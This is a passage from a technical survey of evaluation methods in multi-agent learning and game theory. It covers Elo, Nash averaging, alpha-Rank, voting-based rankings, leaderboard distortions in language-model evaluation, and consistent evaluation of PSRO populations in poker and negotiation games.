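*Using Reinforcement Learning to Validate Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (Wright, 2016) applied this test to a simulated stock market with 25 ordinary traders and one market maker, who profits by standing ready to both buy and sell. The market was a continuous double auction, in which traders can place offers to buy or sell at any time and a trade happens whenever two offers match. An earlier study by Wah and Wellman had found equilibria using 13 simple trading strategies, each demanding a random profit within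 a fixed range. The study's conclusions about how market makers affect other traders depended on those equilibria.

Wright replaced one ordinary trader with a learner. Each time it could place an order, the learner saw how much time was left and how much it would gain by buying or selling immediately. It then chose how much profit to demand, or placed no order. It could therefore learn policies that none of the 13 strategies could express. The test included all 25 traders, so it could also expose errors from the player reduction used in the original study.

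In the main test, the learner followed the same rule as the other traders: a coin flip decided whether it had to buy or sell each time it entered the market. Wright also ran two checks to see whether the learner could find a better strategy when one existed. One replaced the equilibrium with an arbitrary mixture of strategies, and the other let the learner choose whether to buy or sell. The table shows average payoffs in three markets, which differ in how often each trader gets to act:

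| Average visits per trader | Equilibrium | Learner, same rules | Learner, free to buy or sell | Arbitrary mixture | Learner against that mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.5** | 63.7 | 65.6 ± 2.6 | 117.9 | 54.7 | 61.1 ± 2.7 |
| **2** | 231.9 | 242.2 ± 13 | 385.1 | 193.5 | 231.9 ± 13 |
| **5** | 426.7 | 422.7 ± 21 | 561.2 | 431.7 | 471.9 ± 21 |

Under the same rules, the learner never did significantly better than the equilibrium. Some versions of its policy looked better at first, but only because Wright had picked the best of many noisy results. The advantage disappeared when Wright simulated them again. Against the arbitrary mixtures, the learner gained between 9 and 20 percent, so it could find improvements of that size.

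This is good evidence that no large and easily learned improvement exists within the learner's range of policies. Smaller improvements could have gone unnoticed, since the 95 percent confidence intervals extend to gains of 4 to 10 percent. Wright also stresses that there are far too many possible policies to search completely, so failing to find a better one proves nothing about the untested ones. Each trained policy can only raise the lower bound on regret.

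A failed search is also less informative when the search algorithm is weak. Wright tried a third algorithm, which plans ahead by simulating many possible futures before each order. In the market with the most frequent trading, it earned only 245 against the equilibrium, less than a policy that acted at random, so its failure to beat 426.7 is not evidence that the equilibrium is sound. Without the comparison with random play and the tests against arbitrary mixtures, a failed search could easily be mistaken for evidence of stability.

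The learner gained most when it could choose whether to buy or sell, which raised its payoff by 32 to 85 percent. If the coin flip that otherwise makes this choice is part of the market under study, the learner had an unfair advantage and the equilibrium still holds. If the coin flip is only a convenience of the simulation, the study left out an option that real traders have, and a trader who used it would earn much more than one who played the equilibrium strategy.

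## Why do rankings shift when copies or weak agents are added?

Even when no important policy is missing, the sample may contain some policies many times and others only once. Tournaments often include several versions of the same program, and a training run can save hundreds of similar policies. A ranking based on average results then depends on the makeup of the sample as well as on how well each policy plays.

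### Elo as an average over the entrants

The Elo system gives each player $i$ a rating $r_i$ and predicts that $i$ beats $j$ with probability

$$\hat{p}_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+10^{(r_j-r_i)/400}}.$$

After each game, a player's rating changes by $K(S-\hat{p})$, where $S$ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and $K$ is usually 16 or 32. A player with a 200-point lead should win 76 percent of the time, so with $K=32$ it gains about 8 points for a win and loses about 24 for a defeat.

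Balduzzi and colleagues (2018) show that Elo ratings settle when each player's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. Many different sets of results have the same win totals and therefore produce the same ratings, which is why Elo mispredicts which of the three Go programs is likely to beat which. The totals also depend on which opponents entered and how many copies of each.

To show the effect of copies, Balduzzi and colleagues express results as log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the win rate. An even match has log-odds of 0, and a 99 percent win rate has log-odds of about 4.6. On this scale, Elo is essentially a plain average over all opponents. In their example, A nearly always beats B, B nearly always beats C, and C nearly always beats A:

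| | vs A | vs B | vs C | Average | Average with two copies of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | 4.6 | −4.6 | 0 | −1.15 |
| **B** | −4.6 | 0 | 4.6 | 0 | 1.15 |
| **C** | 4.6 | −4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

B now looks best because its victory over C counts twice, although no agent plays differently. Fitting Elo ratings to the four entrants puts B about 90 points above the two copies of C and A about 90 points below them. These ratings predict that B beats A in 74 percent of games, but A actually wins 99 percent.

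Copies can also distort ratings when there is no cycle. A 2023 paper on voting by Lanctot and colleagues considers three agents: A beats B 55 percent of the time, B beats C 52 percent, and A beats C 90 percent. With one copy of each, Elo predicts that A beats C 78 percent of the time. With ten copies of B, the prediction falls to about 63 percent, because the ratings are now fitted mostly to the close matches against B.

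Weak agents have a similar effect. In the invented match between Steady, Crusher and Novice, both Elo and a plain average rank Crusher first only because Novice takes part.

### Weighting opponents by an equilibrium

Balduzzi and colleagues propose replacing the plain average with a weighted one. They treat the matrix $A$ of log-odds as a zero-sum game in which two players each choose an agent, and they find an equilibrium mixture $p^*$. Each agent's rating is its average result against that mixture:

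$$n = A\,p^*.$$

A game can have several equilibria, so Nash averaging uses the one with maximum entropy, which spreads probability most evenly.

In the example with one copy of C, the equilibrium gives each agent a weight of one third. With two copies, C's third can be divided between them in any proportion without changing how anyone does against the mixture. The maximum-entropy equilibrium gives each copy one sixth. All four agents still have a rating of 0, which is correct because none is better than the others. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that adding copies never changes the ratings, a property called clone invariance.

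Weak agents usually don't affect equilibrium-based ratings, because an equilibrium gives them no weight. With Steady, Crusher and Novice, Nash averaging puts all the weight on Steady. The ratings are 0 for Steady, −0.1 for Crusher and −0.2 for Novice, and they would be the same with a hundred Novices. But because only results against Steady count, Novice looks almost as good as Crusher, even though Crusher beats it 95 percent of the time.

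The method can weight tasks as well as opponents. One player chooses an agent, the other chooses a task, and the agent's score is what the first player wins and the second loses. When Balduzzi and colleagues applied this to 20 agents, including a human baseline, on 54 Atari games, the human tied for first with the best programs. The researchers concluded that the programs' apparent superiority in 2018 came from a benchmark with too many games that suited them and too few that tested specifically human skills.

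### Where Nash averaging is fragile

Nash averaging corrects for agents that appear too often, but not for agents that nobody submitted. If no entrant has a certain weakness, tasks that would expose it look the same as tasks that wouldn't. Balduzzi and colleagues therefore expect the method to work best with a diverse set of agents and tasks.

The ratings can also jump when the results barely change. Balduzzi and colleagues mix a cyclic game with a transitive one, where $\varepsilon$ is the strength of the transitive part:

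$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & -1\\ -1 & 0 & 1\\ 1 & -1 & 0\end{pmatrix} + \varepsilon \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 2\\ -1 & 0 & 1\\ -2 & -1 & 0\end{pmatrix}.$$

While $\varepsilon$ is below one half, the three agents form a cycle and all have a rating of 0. Above one half, the first agent beats both of the others and takes all the weight. The table shows what happens on either side of the switch:

| | Weight at $\varepsilon = 0.49$ | Rating | Weight at $\varepsilon = 0.51$ | Rating | Plain average before and after |
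|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1** | 0.497 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.49, 0.51 |
| **Agent 2** | 0.007 | 0 | 0 | −1.51 | 0, 0 |
| **Agent 3** | 0.497 | 0 | 0 | −0.02 | −0.49, −0.51 |

Only the match between agents 1 and 3 changes winner, as agent 1's win rate rises from 49.5 to 50.5 percent. Agent 2 falls from a tie for first to a clear last, although its own win rates move by less than half a percentage point. Sampling noise could easily cause such a change. Small payoff errors still cause only small regret, so the mixture remains hard to beat, but they can make a published ranking unreliable.

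Users may also disagree with the weights. An equilibrium over tasks is adversarial because the task player picks tasks on which the agents do badly. When Lanctot and colleagues applied Nash averaging to eight Atari agents, it gave weight to only four of the 54 games. After they added a human and an agent that acted at random, it again gave weight to four games, but only one was from the original four, and the human replaced one of the four agents tied for first. On AgentBench, which tests language models on eight tasks such as web shopping and operating databases, Nash averaging put 86.5 percent of the weight on the only task where GPT-4 did not come first, so GPT-4 tied with GPT-3.5 Turbo.

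The scores also have to be on a common scale. With raw Atari scores, all the weight would go to the skiing game because its scores are large negative numbers. Lanctot and colleagues rescaled every game to run from 0 to 1. Rescaling gives entrants another way to affect the ranking, since a new highest or lowest score on a game changes everyone else's rescaled score.

### α-Rank and time spent on each policy

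α-Rank, which Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2019), in *α-Rank*, introduced, doesn't solve for an equilibrium. It imagines a population of $m$ individuals that all use the same policy. Occasionally, one individual switches at random to another policy. Individuals tend to copy whoever earns more, until the new policy has either died out or taken over. If the new policy earns $\Delta$ more than the old one, it takes over with probability

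$$\rho = \frac{1-e^{-\alpha\Delta}}{1-e^{-m\alpha\Delta}},$$

or $1/m$ if $\Delta = 0$. The parameter $\alpha$ sets how much payoffs matter. When it is large, a better policy almost always takes over and a worse one almost never does. A policy's score is the share of time that the population spends on it in the long run.

With several players, the method ranks combinations of policies. In *Ranking Joint Policies in Dynamic Games using Evolutionary Dynamics*, Koliou and Vouros (2025) used it to find stable combinations of playing styles for agents that colour a graph together.

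In the limit of large $\alpha$, α-Rank's scores depend only on which option wins each comparison, so multiplying all payoffs by a positive number or adding a constant to them doesn't change the scores. In a lopsided version of rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium plays the three options with probabilities 1/16, 5/8 and 5/16, but α-Rank gives each one third because each option replaces one of the others and is replaced by the other.

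α-Rank is not clone-invariant. In the cycle of A, B and C, each policy has a score of one third. With two copies of C, a population that plays A can be taken over by either copy, so it moves on twice as fast. A population that plays B can still be taken over only by A. The scores become 0.2 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.2 for each copy of C, so B looks best, just as it does under Elo.

### Counting tasks as votes

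Voting methods don't need scores on a common scale, because they use only the agents' ranking on each task. Lanctot and colleagues recommend a method called maximal lotteries. For each pair of agents, it counts the tasks on which the first ranks higher and subtracts the number on which the second does. It then solves the matrix of these margins as a zero-sum game, which gives each agent a probability. An agent that wins every pairwise comparison gets a probability of 1.

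Copies of an agent have no effect on maximal lotteries, for the same reason as in Nash averaging. Ranked pairs and Schulze, two other voting methods in the comparison, are also clone-invariant, but Borda and plurality voting are not. Copies of a task do affect the result, because each copy counts as an extra vote.

Suppose agent A scores 90 and B scores 89 on six tasks, while A scores 10 and B scores 90 on another five. If each task counts as one vote, A wins 6 to 5, although its average score is about 54 and B's is about 89. If someone adds two copies of a task that B wins, B wins 7 to 6. Voting ignores how large the differences in score are, and anyone who can add tasks can change the result.

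Lanctot and colleagues consider the second feature an advantage because it lets an evaluator give an important task more weight by repeating it. Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, argue that ignoring only copied agents isn't enough when anyone can submit tasks. Both positions make sense in their own setting. Designers who choose a benchmark's tasks carefully can repeat the ones they consider important, but on an open website repetition may only reflect what the most active users happened to type.

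On the Atari data, all nine voting methods that Lanctot and colleagues tried ranked the same agent, Rainbow, first. Rainbow still won every pairwise comparison after the human and the random agent were added, and the order of the original eight agents hardly changed. The methods differed more in the board game Diplomacy, where the researchers used 28,049 games between humans to predict the finishing order in 3,000 others. Copeland's method, which counts pairwise victories, made significantly fewer errors than Elo, but Borda made significantly more.

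Despite these problems, Elo often works well in practice. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2026) compared methods for choosing which agents and tasks to test next, and measured how quickly each approached the correct ranking. Elo was consistently reliable. Soft Condorcet Optimization, a newer voting method, did about as well on artificial data and significantly better on Atari. Elo can therefore still be a reasonable choice when data is scarce, although a method that learns a ranking quickly may not resist entrants who want to distort it.

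### What happens when developers chase a rating

Language models are now the most prominent case of open evaluation. On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, users submit a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models, and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores using the Bradley–Terry model, which has the same prediction formula as Elo but fits all the results at once. The scores therefore average over prompts as well as opponents.

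Liu and colleagues simulated what happens when developers try to maximise such a rating. Each model has an ability level for each of several skills, and each prompt tests a mixture of those skills. A model's advantage on a prompt is the difference between its abilities and its rival's, weighted by that mixture. In each round, a developer adds a new model built to get the highest rating.

Under Elo, the models became increasingly specialised in whichever skill the initial prompts tested most. If the average prompt is 60 percent coding and 40 percent writing, one unit of improvement in coding raises the rating by 0.6 and one in writing by 0.4, so a developer who cares only about the rating works on coding. The specialisation got worse when each round also added new prompts, chosen for how well they separated the existing models. The models differed most in the skill that developers were already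 working on, so the new prompts tested that skill too. With ratings based on an equilibrium, the emphasis moved between skills and the models remained well-rounded.

Real developers have goals besides a high rating, so the simulation shows a pressure on them but doesn't predict what they will do. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found some evidence of the same pressure in a training experiment. As they raised the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70 percent, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. The benefits on other tasks were limited.

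Fixed benchmarks can also test one ability several times. *Open LLM Leaderboard v2* combined six benchmarks, but *BenchScope* (2026) estimates from the results of 4,576 models that they provide only about 1.7 independent signals. Two of them, BBH and MMLU-Pro, rank the models almost identically (correlation 0.96), so an average over all six counts nearly the same information twice.

### Clone-invariant ratings for three players

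Liu and colleagues rate models and prompts together using a three-player game in which a "king" and a "rebel" each choose a model and a third player chooses a prompt. The king scores between −1 and 1 depending on whose answer is better, and the rebel gets the opposite score. If the rebel picks the same model as the king, it scores −1, which gives it a reason to choose a different one. The prompt player scores higher the more the two answers differ in quality, so it prefers prompts that separate good models to prompts that every model fails. A model's rating is how much the king would gain or lose by switching from its equilibrium strategy to that model.

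This game is not zero-sum, so different equilibria can give different ratings, and adding copies can change which equilibrium the usual methods choose. A common method starts from the uniform mixture and follows a path to an equilibrium. With options A and B, the path starts with half the probability on each. With nine copies of B, it starts with 90 percent on B and may end at a different equilibrium. Liu and colleagues replace ordinary entropy, which the uniform mixture maximizes, with a measure that counts options with identical payoffs as a single option. The path then starts with half the probability on B, however many copies there are.

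One experiment compared Elo and equilibrium rankings of 17 language models on 500 prompts, then added copies of prompts on which the top-ranked model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, did badly. Adding 250 copies moved it well down the Elo ranking, but it stayed first in the equilibrium ranking even after 500. Gemini 1.5 Pro also judged all the answers, and language models may favour their own, so its first place is weak evidence of its quality. The stability of the ranking doesn't depend on the judge being fair, though. Equilibrium rankings are guaranteed to stay the same only when the copies are exact, but near-copies shifted them only gradually.

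Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Deviation Ratings*, avoid having to choose an equilibrium. They use coarse correlated equilibria, in which a shared random draw tells each player what to play, and no player could do better by committing in advance to one strategy. If $\sigma$ is the distribution of these draws and $G_p$ is player $p$'s payoff, the rating of a strategy $a'$ is what the player would gain by always using it:

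$$r_p(a') = \sum_a \sigma(a)\big[G_p(a',a_{-p}) - G_p(a)\big].$$

No rating can be above zero, because a positive rating would mean that the player would gain by deviating. The algorithm chooses a distribution $\sigma$ that makes the highest rating as low as possible, fixes the ratings that can't go any lower, and repeats this for the rest. Several distributions may do this, but they all give the same ratings. A copy of a strategy only repeats a condition the algorithm already has to satisfy, so adding one doesn't change the ratings. Marris and colleagues prove that this holds for any number of players, and that a strategy never gets a lower rating than one it dominates. In two-player zero-sum games, the ratings equal those of Nash averaging, apart from a constant.

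The method ranked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B and Gemini 1.5 Pro joint first on August 2024 results from LiveBench, which tests language models on 18 tasks. Each had a different strength, such as code generation for Claude and summarising for Gemini. A tie is reasonable if nobody knows which tasks matter most, but a user who needs to pick one model would still have to decide how much each task matters.

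Clone invariance doesn't protect against missing strategies. Marris and colleagues drew many mixed strategies from a variant of rock-paper-scissors. They could make a plain average favour rock, paper or scissors by drawing more strategies from one region than another, while the ratings from their own method stayed equal. But when they left out every strategy that mostly played scissors, the cycle disappeared and paper had the advantage.

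### Entering many versions and publishing the best

Singh and colleagues examined how Chatbot Arena treated its entrants between January 2024 and April 2025, using data on two million comparisons. Several of them work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They found that a few companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4.

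To measure the advantage, they entered two identical copies of one of Cohere's models without telling the organisers. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the gap is what chance would produce. A company that could publish only the higher score would still gain from it. If those margins are 95 percent confidence intervals, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 21 points too high on average. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

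Clone-invariant ratings wouldn't prevent this, because they ignore copies only if the copies have the same measured results. Here the copies' results differ by chance, and the company selects the copy with the highest score. Singh and colleagues recommend that the site publish every score and limit how many versions a company can test.

Some models also appeared in far more comparisons than others. A single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34 percent of a day's comparisons, while no model from the smaller company Reka exceeded 3.3 percent. The site had effectively retired 205 of 243 public models without announcing it, and its official list of retired models included only 47. Bradley–Terry scores can compare two models that were never compared directly, but only through chains of shared opponents. Removing models can break these chains, and it can leave an old model with a score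 based on opponents and prompts that newer models never faced.

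## How should two training methods be compared?

If you run PSRO twice from the same starting policy, once with a Nash solver and once with a uniform solver, the two populations soon contain different policies. Each population has its own payoff matrix, so regret in one matrix can't be compared with regret in the other. In small games, researchers can measure exploitability in the full game instead. But exploitability is measured for a particular mixture of policies, and even two policies have infinitely many mixtures, so researchers must choose which mixture represents each population.

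### The same solver for every population

An obvious choice is the mixture that the method itself uses in training. Wang and colleagues show that this can make identical populations look different. In the three-strategy game used earlier to compare solvers, both methods have $a_1$ and $a_3$ after one round. Suppose each player chooses $a_3$ with probability $q$ and $a_1$ otherwise. Against this mixture, $a_2$ earns $0.1 + 1.9q$ and $a_3$ earns $3 - 3q$, while the mixture earns 0 against itself. Exploitability, the sum of both players' regrets, is therefore

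$$E(q) = 2\max(0.1 + 1.9q,\; 3 - 3q).$$

The uniform mixture has $q = 0.5$ and an exploitability of 3. The equilibrium of the two-policy matrix has $q = 1$ and an exploitability of 4. Scoring each method with its own solver would therefore make the method with the uniform solver look better, although both methods found the same policies.

The table continues both runs and scores each population in three ways:

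| Population | Uniform mixture | Equilibrium of the matrix | Best possible mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both methods, round 1:** $a_1, a_3$ | 3.00 | 4.00 | 2.45 |
| **Uniform solver, round 2:** $a_1, a_3, a_3$ | 2.73 | 4.00 | 2.45 |
| **Uniform solver, round 3:** $a_1, a_3, a_3, a_2$ | 2.05 | 0 | 0 |
| **Nash solver, round 2:** $a_1, a_3, a_2$ | 1.40 | 0 | 0 |

In round 2, the uniform solver's own score improves from 3.00 to 2.73, even though training produced only a copy of $a_3$.

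Researchers can use one solver to choose training opponents and another to choose the mixture they evaluate. Wang and colleagues argue that the evaluation solver must be the same for every population, whatever solver trained it, and call this the consistency criterion. Several earlier studies had broken it, including the original PSRO paper and one from their own group. OpenSpiel, a widely used library of games and algorithms, also scored each method with the solver used to train it.

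Scoring each method with its own solver can also mislead in larger games. In a random zero-sum game with 100 strategies per player, it made the uniform solver appear to be ahead for the first 30 rounds. The lead disappeared when Wang and colleagues scored both methods with the same measure.

Scoring each method with its own solver makes sense for measuring how well the method would play if training stopped now, because it would use the mixture its solver produces. The score doesn't show which method has found the more useful policies.

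### The best mixture a population contains

Using the same solver throughout can give a misleading comparison if the solver is poor. The uniform mixture still has an exploitability of 2.05 after $a_2$ is added to the population, although playing $a_2$ alone is the equilibrium of the full game.

Wang and colleagues therefore recommend evaluating each population at its minimum-regret profile, which Jordan, Schvartzman and Wellman proposed in 2010. This is the mixture that achieves the lowest exploitability, the quantity Global PSRO uses to choose new policies:

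$$\min_{\sigma \in \Delta(X)} \sum_i \text{regret}_i(\sigma).$$

Here $\Delta(X)$ contains every mixture of the sampled policies $X$, but the regrets allow responses from outside $X$. When $X$ contains $a_1$ and $a_3$, the minimum is where responding with $a_2$ earns the same as responding with $a_3$, $0.1 + 1.9q = 3 - 3q$. This gives $q = 2.9/4.9$, the earlier mixture with 59 percent on $a_3$, and an exploitability of about 2.45. Putting more weight on $a_3$ raises an opponent's gain from $a_2$, and putting less raises its gain from $a_3$.

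No mixture of these two policies gets below 2.45, so any further improvement requires a new policy. The minimum therefore measures what the population covers. Adding a policy never raises it, because all the old mixtures are still available, and adding a copy of an existing policy leaves it unchanged. The minimum is zero exactly when the full game has an equilibrium that uses only policies in the population.

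Finding the minimum is difficult because it requires a best response from the full game for each mixture considered, and in a large game each response may take a whole training run. In general-sum games, the search can also stop at a mixture that is better than those nearby but not the best overall. In a two-player zero-sum game, the players' own payoffs cancel when the regrets are added, leaving a sum of maxima of linear functions, whose local minima are all global. Zhang and colleagues point out that general-sum games with more players lack this structure.

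Global PSRO's estimation method avoids training a separate response to every mixture of policies. It adjusts the mixture in small steps while a neural network keeps learning to beat it. If the network learns too slowly, the method underestimates how exploitable the mixture is. Choosing new policies with exact values instead of these estimates improved Global PSRO only modestly, so the estimates were already accurate enough to be useful in the small games tested.

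Wang and colleagues tried a method that takes less computation because it needs only one best response for each policy in the population. The highest possible payoff is 3 against $a_1$ and 2 against $a_3$, so an opponent earns at most $3(1-q) + 2q = 3 - q$ against a mixture that plays $a_3$ with probability $q$. Minimizing this bound selects $a_3$ alone, which has an exploitability of 4 instead of 2.45. The bound is loose because it lets the opponent answer $a_1$ with $a_3$ and $a_3$ with $a_2$, as if it knew in advance which policy it would face.

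They tested an approximation that minimizes the larger of the two players' bounds on regret, using 30 small populations from random zero-sum games with payoffs between −1,000 and 1,000. Average exploitability was 314 with the approximation, 222 with the minimum-regret profile and 470 with the equilibrium of the population's matrix. The approximation did worse than the equilibrium in six of the 30 populations.

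A minimum-regret profile can also serve as the training opponent, as in Anytime PSRO. In Zhang and colleagues' test on 13-card Goofspiel, Anytime PSRO had an estimated exploitability of 0.404 after 19.2 million steps, compared with 0.579 for PSRO with a Nash solver. After 153.6 million steps, the two were nearly equal, at 0.191 and 0.193. Zhang and colleagues scored every method by the best mixture they could find in its population, so these figures satisfy the consistency criterion.

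If the minimum-regret profile is too hard to compute, Wang and colleagues suggest trying several solvers on all the populations and choosing the one that gives the lowest total exploitability. The solver may change from round to round, but it must be the same for every method in each round.

### What consistency changed in poker

Wang and colleagues compared training with the Nash solver, the uniform solver and projected replicator dynamics in Kuhn and Leduc poker. When they evaluated every population at the equilibrium of its matrix, the Nash solver beat the uniform solver in both games.

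Evaluating these populations with the uniform mixture was misleading. In Leduc poker, it made the Nash solver's populations seem to get worse over much of the run, although adding policies can't make the best available mixture worse. Wang and colleagues suspect that the later policies are good at exploiting the current equilibrium but bad at poker overall. The population must include them to rule out exploitable mixtures, even if they should hardly ever be played. In Kuhn poker, the uniform solver's populations looked far from a solution even after 100 rounds when evaluated with the uniform mixture. Evaluating them at equilibrium showed much faster progress after about round 20.

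In Leduc poker, projected replicator dynamics looked far better than the Nash solver when each method was scored with its own solver. The two differed little when both were scored with equilibrium evaluation. But projected replicator dynamics found less exploitable mixtures than the Nash solver did, even in populations trained with the Nash solver, so Wang and colleagues used it to evaluate both methods. Under this evaluation, the two improved at similar rates at first, and projected replicator dynamics ended with a consistent advantage that was much smaller than in the first comparison.

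### Why pooling can reverse the order

All these measurements need best responses from the full game. Without them, researchers often measure regret within a pool of policies from all the competing methods. This is the shortcut that wrongly favoured the uniform solver in Leduc poker.

A pool of two policies is enough to show how this happens. In the game used earlier to show that a sample's equilibrium can be its worst choice, $b_2$ beats $b_1$ by 1, while $b_3$ beats $b_1$ by 2 and $b_2$ by 5. Suppose one method produces $b_1$ and another produces $b_2$:

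| Policy | Exploitability within the pool | Exploitability in the full game |
|---|---|---|
| $b_1$ | 2 | 4 |
| $b_2$ | 0 | 10 |

The pool contains a policy that beats $b_1$ but none that beats $b_2$, so the more exploitable policy gets a perfect score.

Pooling would give the correct order in a transitive game where payoffs are differences in ratings. A policy's exploitability is then twice the gap between its rating and the highest rating available, so leaving a stronger policy out of the pool would shrink every method's gap by the same amount and preserve the order. In other games, each method's policies may have different weaknesses, and the order can be wrong if the pool's opponents exploit only some of those weaknesses. More runs of the same methods enlarge the pool but may not add the missing kind of opponent. Relative population performance has the same limitation.

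### Evaluating algorithms across training runs

One training run is a weak basis for judging an algorithm, because another random seed can lead to different behaviour. In a negotiation, for example, separate runs may settle on different conventions for making offers. Li and Wellman (2024), in *A Meta-Game Evaluation Framework for Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, treat each algorithm as a strategy that picks one of its trained policies at random. They then estimate a game between the algorithms:

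1. Train every algorithm with ten different seeds.
2. Play the resulting policies against each other, 20,000 games for each pairing.
3. For each algorithm, draw ten of its runs at random, with replacement, and average their payoffs to fill in a matrix of algorithms.
4. Solve the matrix for an equilibrium and calculate each algorithm's regret against it.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 a million times and report the spread of results.

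This bootstrap resamples training runs, with replacement, instead of individual games. Suppose nine runs of an algorithm earn 6 points each and the tenth earns 2. The average is 5.6, but a random draw of ten runs omits the bad one 35 percent of the time and includes it at least twice 26 percent of the time. The interval computed from many such draws shows how much the average depends on that one run.

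Li and Wellman applied the method to 17 algorithms, including three simple hand-written bargaining rules. The algorithms played a negotiation game in which two players take turns proposing how to divide three kinds of goods. Each player has private values for the goods, which total 10 for the whole pool, and both get nothing if they never agree. One version allows ten rounds with no penalty for delay. The other allows 30 rounds, but payoffs shrink by 6.5 percent per round, and the game has a 12.5 percent chance of ending after each round.

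The table shows some of the regrets with 95 percent confidence intervals. R-NaD (regularized Nash dynamics) is a form of self-play that pulls the policy towards a reference policy and updates that reference from time to time. PPO (proximal policy optimization) is a standard policy gradient method. Fictitious co-play trains a policy against opponents of different skill levels, taken from several self-play runs.

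| Method | No penalty for delay | Penalty for delay |
|---|---|---|
| **R-NaD with search during play** | 0.002 ± 0.020 | 0.000 ± 0.001 |
| **R-NaD** | 0.045 ± 0.043 | 0.045 ± 0.010 |
| **PSRO, whole mixture** | 0.417 ± 0.055 | 0.488 ± 0.056 |
| **PSRO, last policy only** | 0.414 ± 0.051 | 0.906 ± 0.213 |
| **PPO self-play with search during play** | 0.480 ± 0.062 | 0.450 ± 0.038 |
| **PPO self-play** | 0.766 ± 0.133 | 0.749 ± 0.059 |
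| **Neural fictitious self-play** | 0.806 ± 0.050 | 0.421 ± 0.011 |
| **Fictitious co-play** | 1.116 ± 0.096 | 0.360 ± 0.026 |

The same four algorithms took the top four places in both versions, in the same order. Three of them searched ahead during play, and the other was R-NaD without search. Adding search improved every network that Li and Wellman tested it on. Fictitious co-play did much better when delay was penalized, probably because its policies tend to reach agreements.

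Ranking the algorithms by average payoff would have given a different order. Without a penalty for delay, PPO with search averaged 6.09 points against all the algorithms and R-NaD averaged 5.98. But R-NaD had less than a tenth of the regret of PPO with search, because it did better against the strong algorithms in the equilibrium.

Li and Wellman also recorded which algorithm was the best response to each of the others. PPO was sometimes the best response to itself, which they read as a sign that self-play overfits to the way it plays. But R-NaD with search was often the best response to itself too, and it had the lowest regret. An algorithm that forms an equilibrium on its own must be a best response to itself, so we can't use this pattern to tell overfitting from good play.

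The regrets compare each method only with the other 16, so they have the same weakness as any other pooled measure. The narrow interval around zero for R-NaD with search shows that none of the others reliably did better against the equilibrium, but a new policy trained against R-NaD might still beat it. With only ten runs per algorithm, the intervals may also miss a rare training failure.

### Population methods against policy gradients

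Exploitability in the full game avoids the pooling problem, but for years researchers could compute it only in very small games. Leduc poker has 936 information states, meaning situations that a player can tell apart. Rudolph and colleagues argue that doing well in such games depends on learning precise probabilities for a few recurring situations. In a large game, a policy has to play well in situations it has never visited. The five test games used by Rudolph and colleagues each have between 6 million and 27 million information states.

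The 7,000 training runs took place in two stages. For each of seven algorithms on each game, the researchers tried 50 randomly chosen combinations of settings with three seeds each. They then retrained the best five combinations with ten new seeds. Using new seeds removes the bias that comes from picking the best of 50 noisy results.

Ordinary policy gradient methods did best, and PSRO usually did badly. An exploitability of 1 here means that the strongest opponent wins every game. In the four board games, the best tenth of PSRO's tested settings had exploitabilities of at most about 0.72 to 0.80, depending on the game, but the median was close to 1. In a separate check on two of these games, magnetic mirror descent had estimated exploitabilities of about 0.14 and 0.20. Those estimates come from play against trained opponents, so the true values may be higher.

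Giving each PSRO response up to 20 times as much training worsened the results, perhaps because the fixed budget then allowed fewer rounds. PSRO occasionally found an exact equilibrium in one version of Hex. The first player can always win that version with a fixed plan, so a good population doesn't need to mix policies.

PSRO's poor performance may come partly from training its responses with deep Q-learning, an older method that learns the value of each action. Stopping training at 10 million steps may also have affected the gap, since all the algorithms still seemed to be improving.

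Tuning matters for policy gradients too. They did best when the bonus for random behaviour had a weight of 0.05 to 0.2, but the defaults in seven popular libraries range from 0 to 0.01. Earlier studies may therefore have rejected self-play because they used settings designed for single-agent tasks.

*GARIP* (2026) is another example of how much settings can matter. It introduces a self-play method whose reference policy is a running average. With default settings, the method's exploitability in Kuhn poker was 0.076, compared with 0.30 for R-NaD and 0.54 for magnetic mirror descent, but the three methods tied when each had its best settings. Fictitious play with exact best responses did better than all three defaults, at 0.043, although exact responses are available only in small games.

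In games with continuous actions, such as choosing any bet size, the result of a comparison depends on how long training lasts. *Regularized Policy Gradient with Learned Mixtures of Gaussians* (Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) uses self-play to train a policy that chooses among several bell-shaped distributions over actions. In sequential games, the method outperformed neural fictitious self-play and matched or beat PSRO's final strategies with 3.5 to 5.5 times fewer samples. It also scaled to full two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, where, after four days of training, it won an average of 0.0135 big blinds (the larger forced bet) per hand over 900,000 hands against Slumbot, a strong poker program. The margin of error was 0.0367 big blinds, so the two were about equal.

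In two-player zero-sum games, then, a population isn't necessary for strong play, and it can be an inefficient way to achieve it on a limited budget. It may still help when the equilibrium mixes many different behaviours. Kubíček and colleagues found that, with longer training, PSRO got closer to equilibrium than their own method in some games. They attribute this to PSRO adding a distribution every round, while their policy has a fixed number of distributions. In the sequential games other than Kuhn poker, they estimated exploitability by training an opponent with PPO, and some of the estimates were negative. True exploitability can't be negative, so in those cases the trained opponent wasn't a best response.

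## What do opponents trained to exploit an agent reveal?

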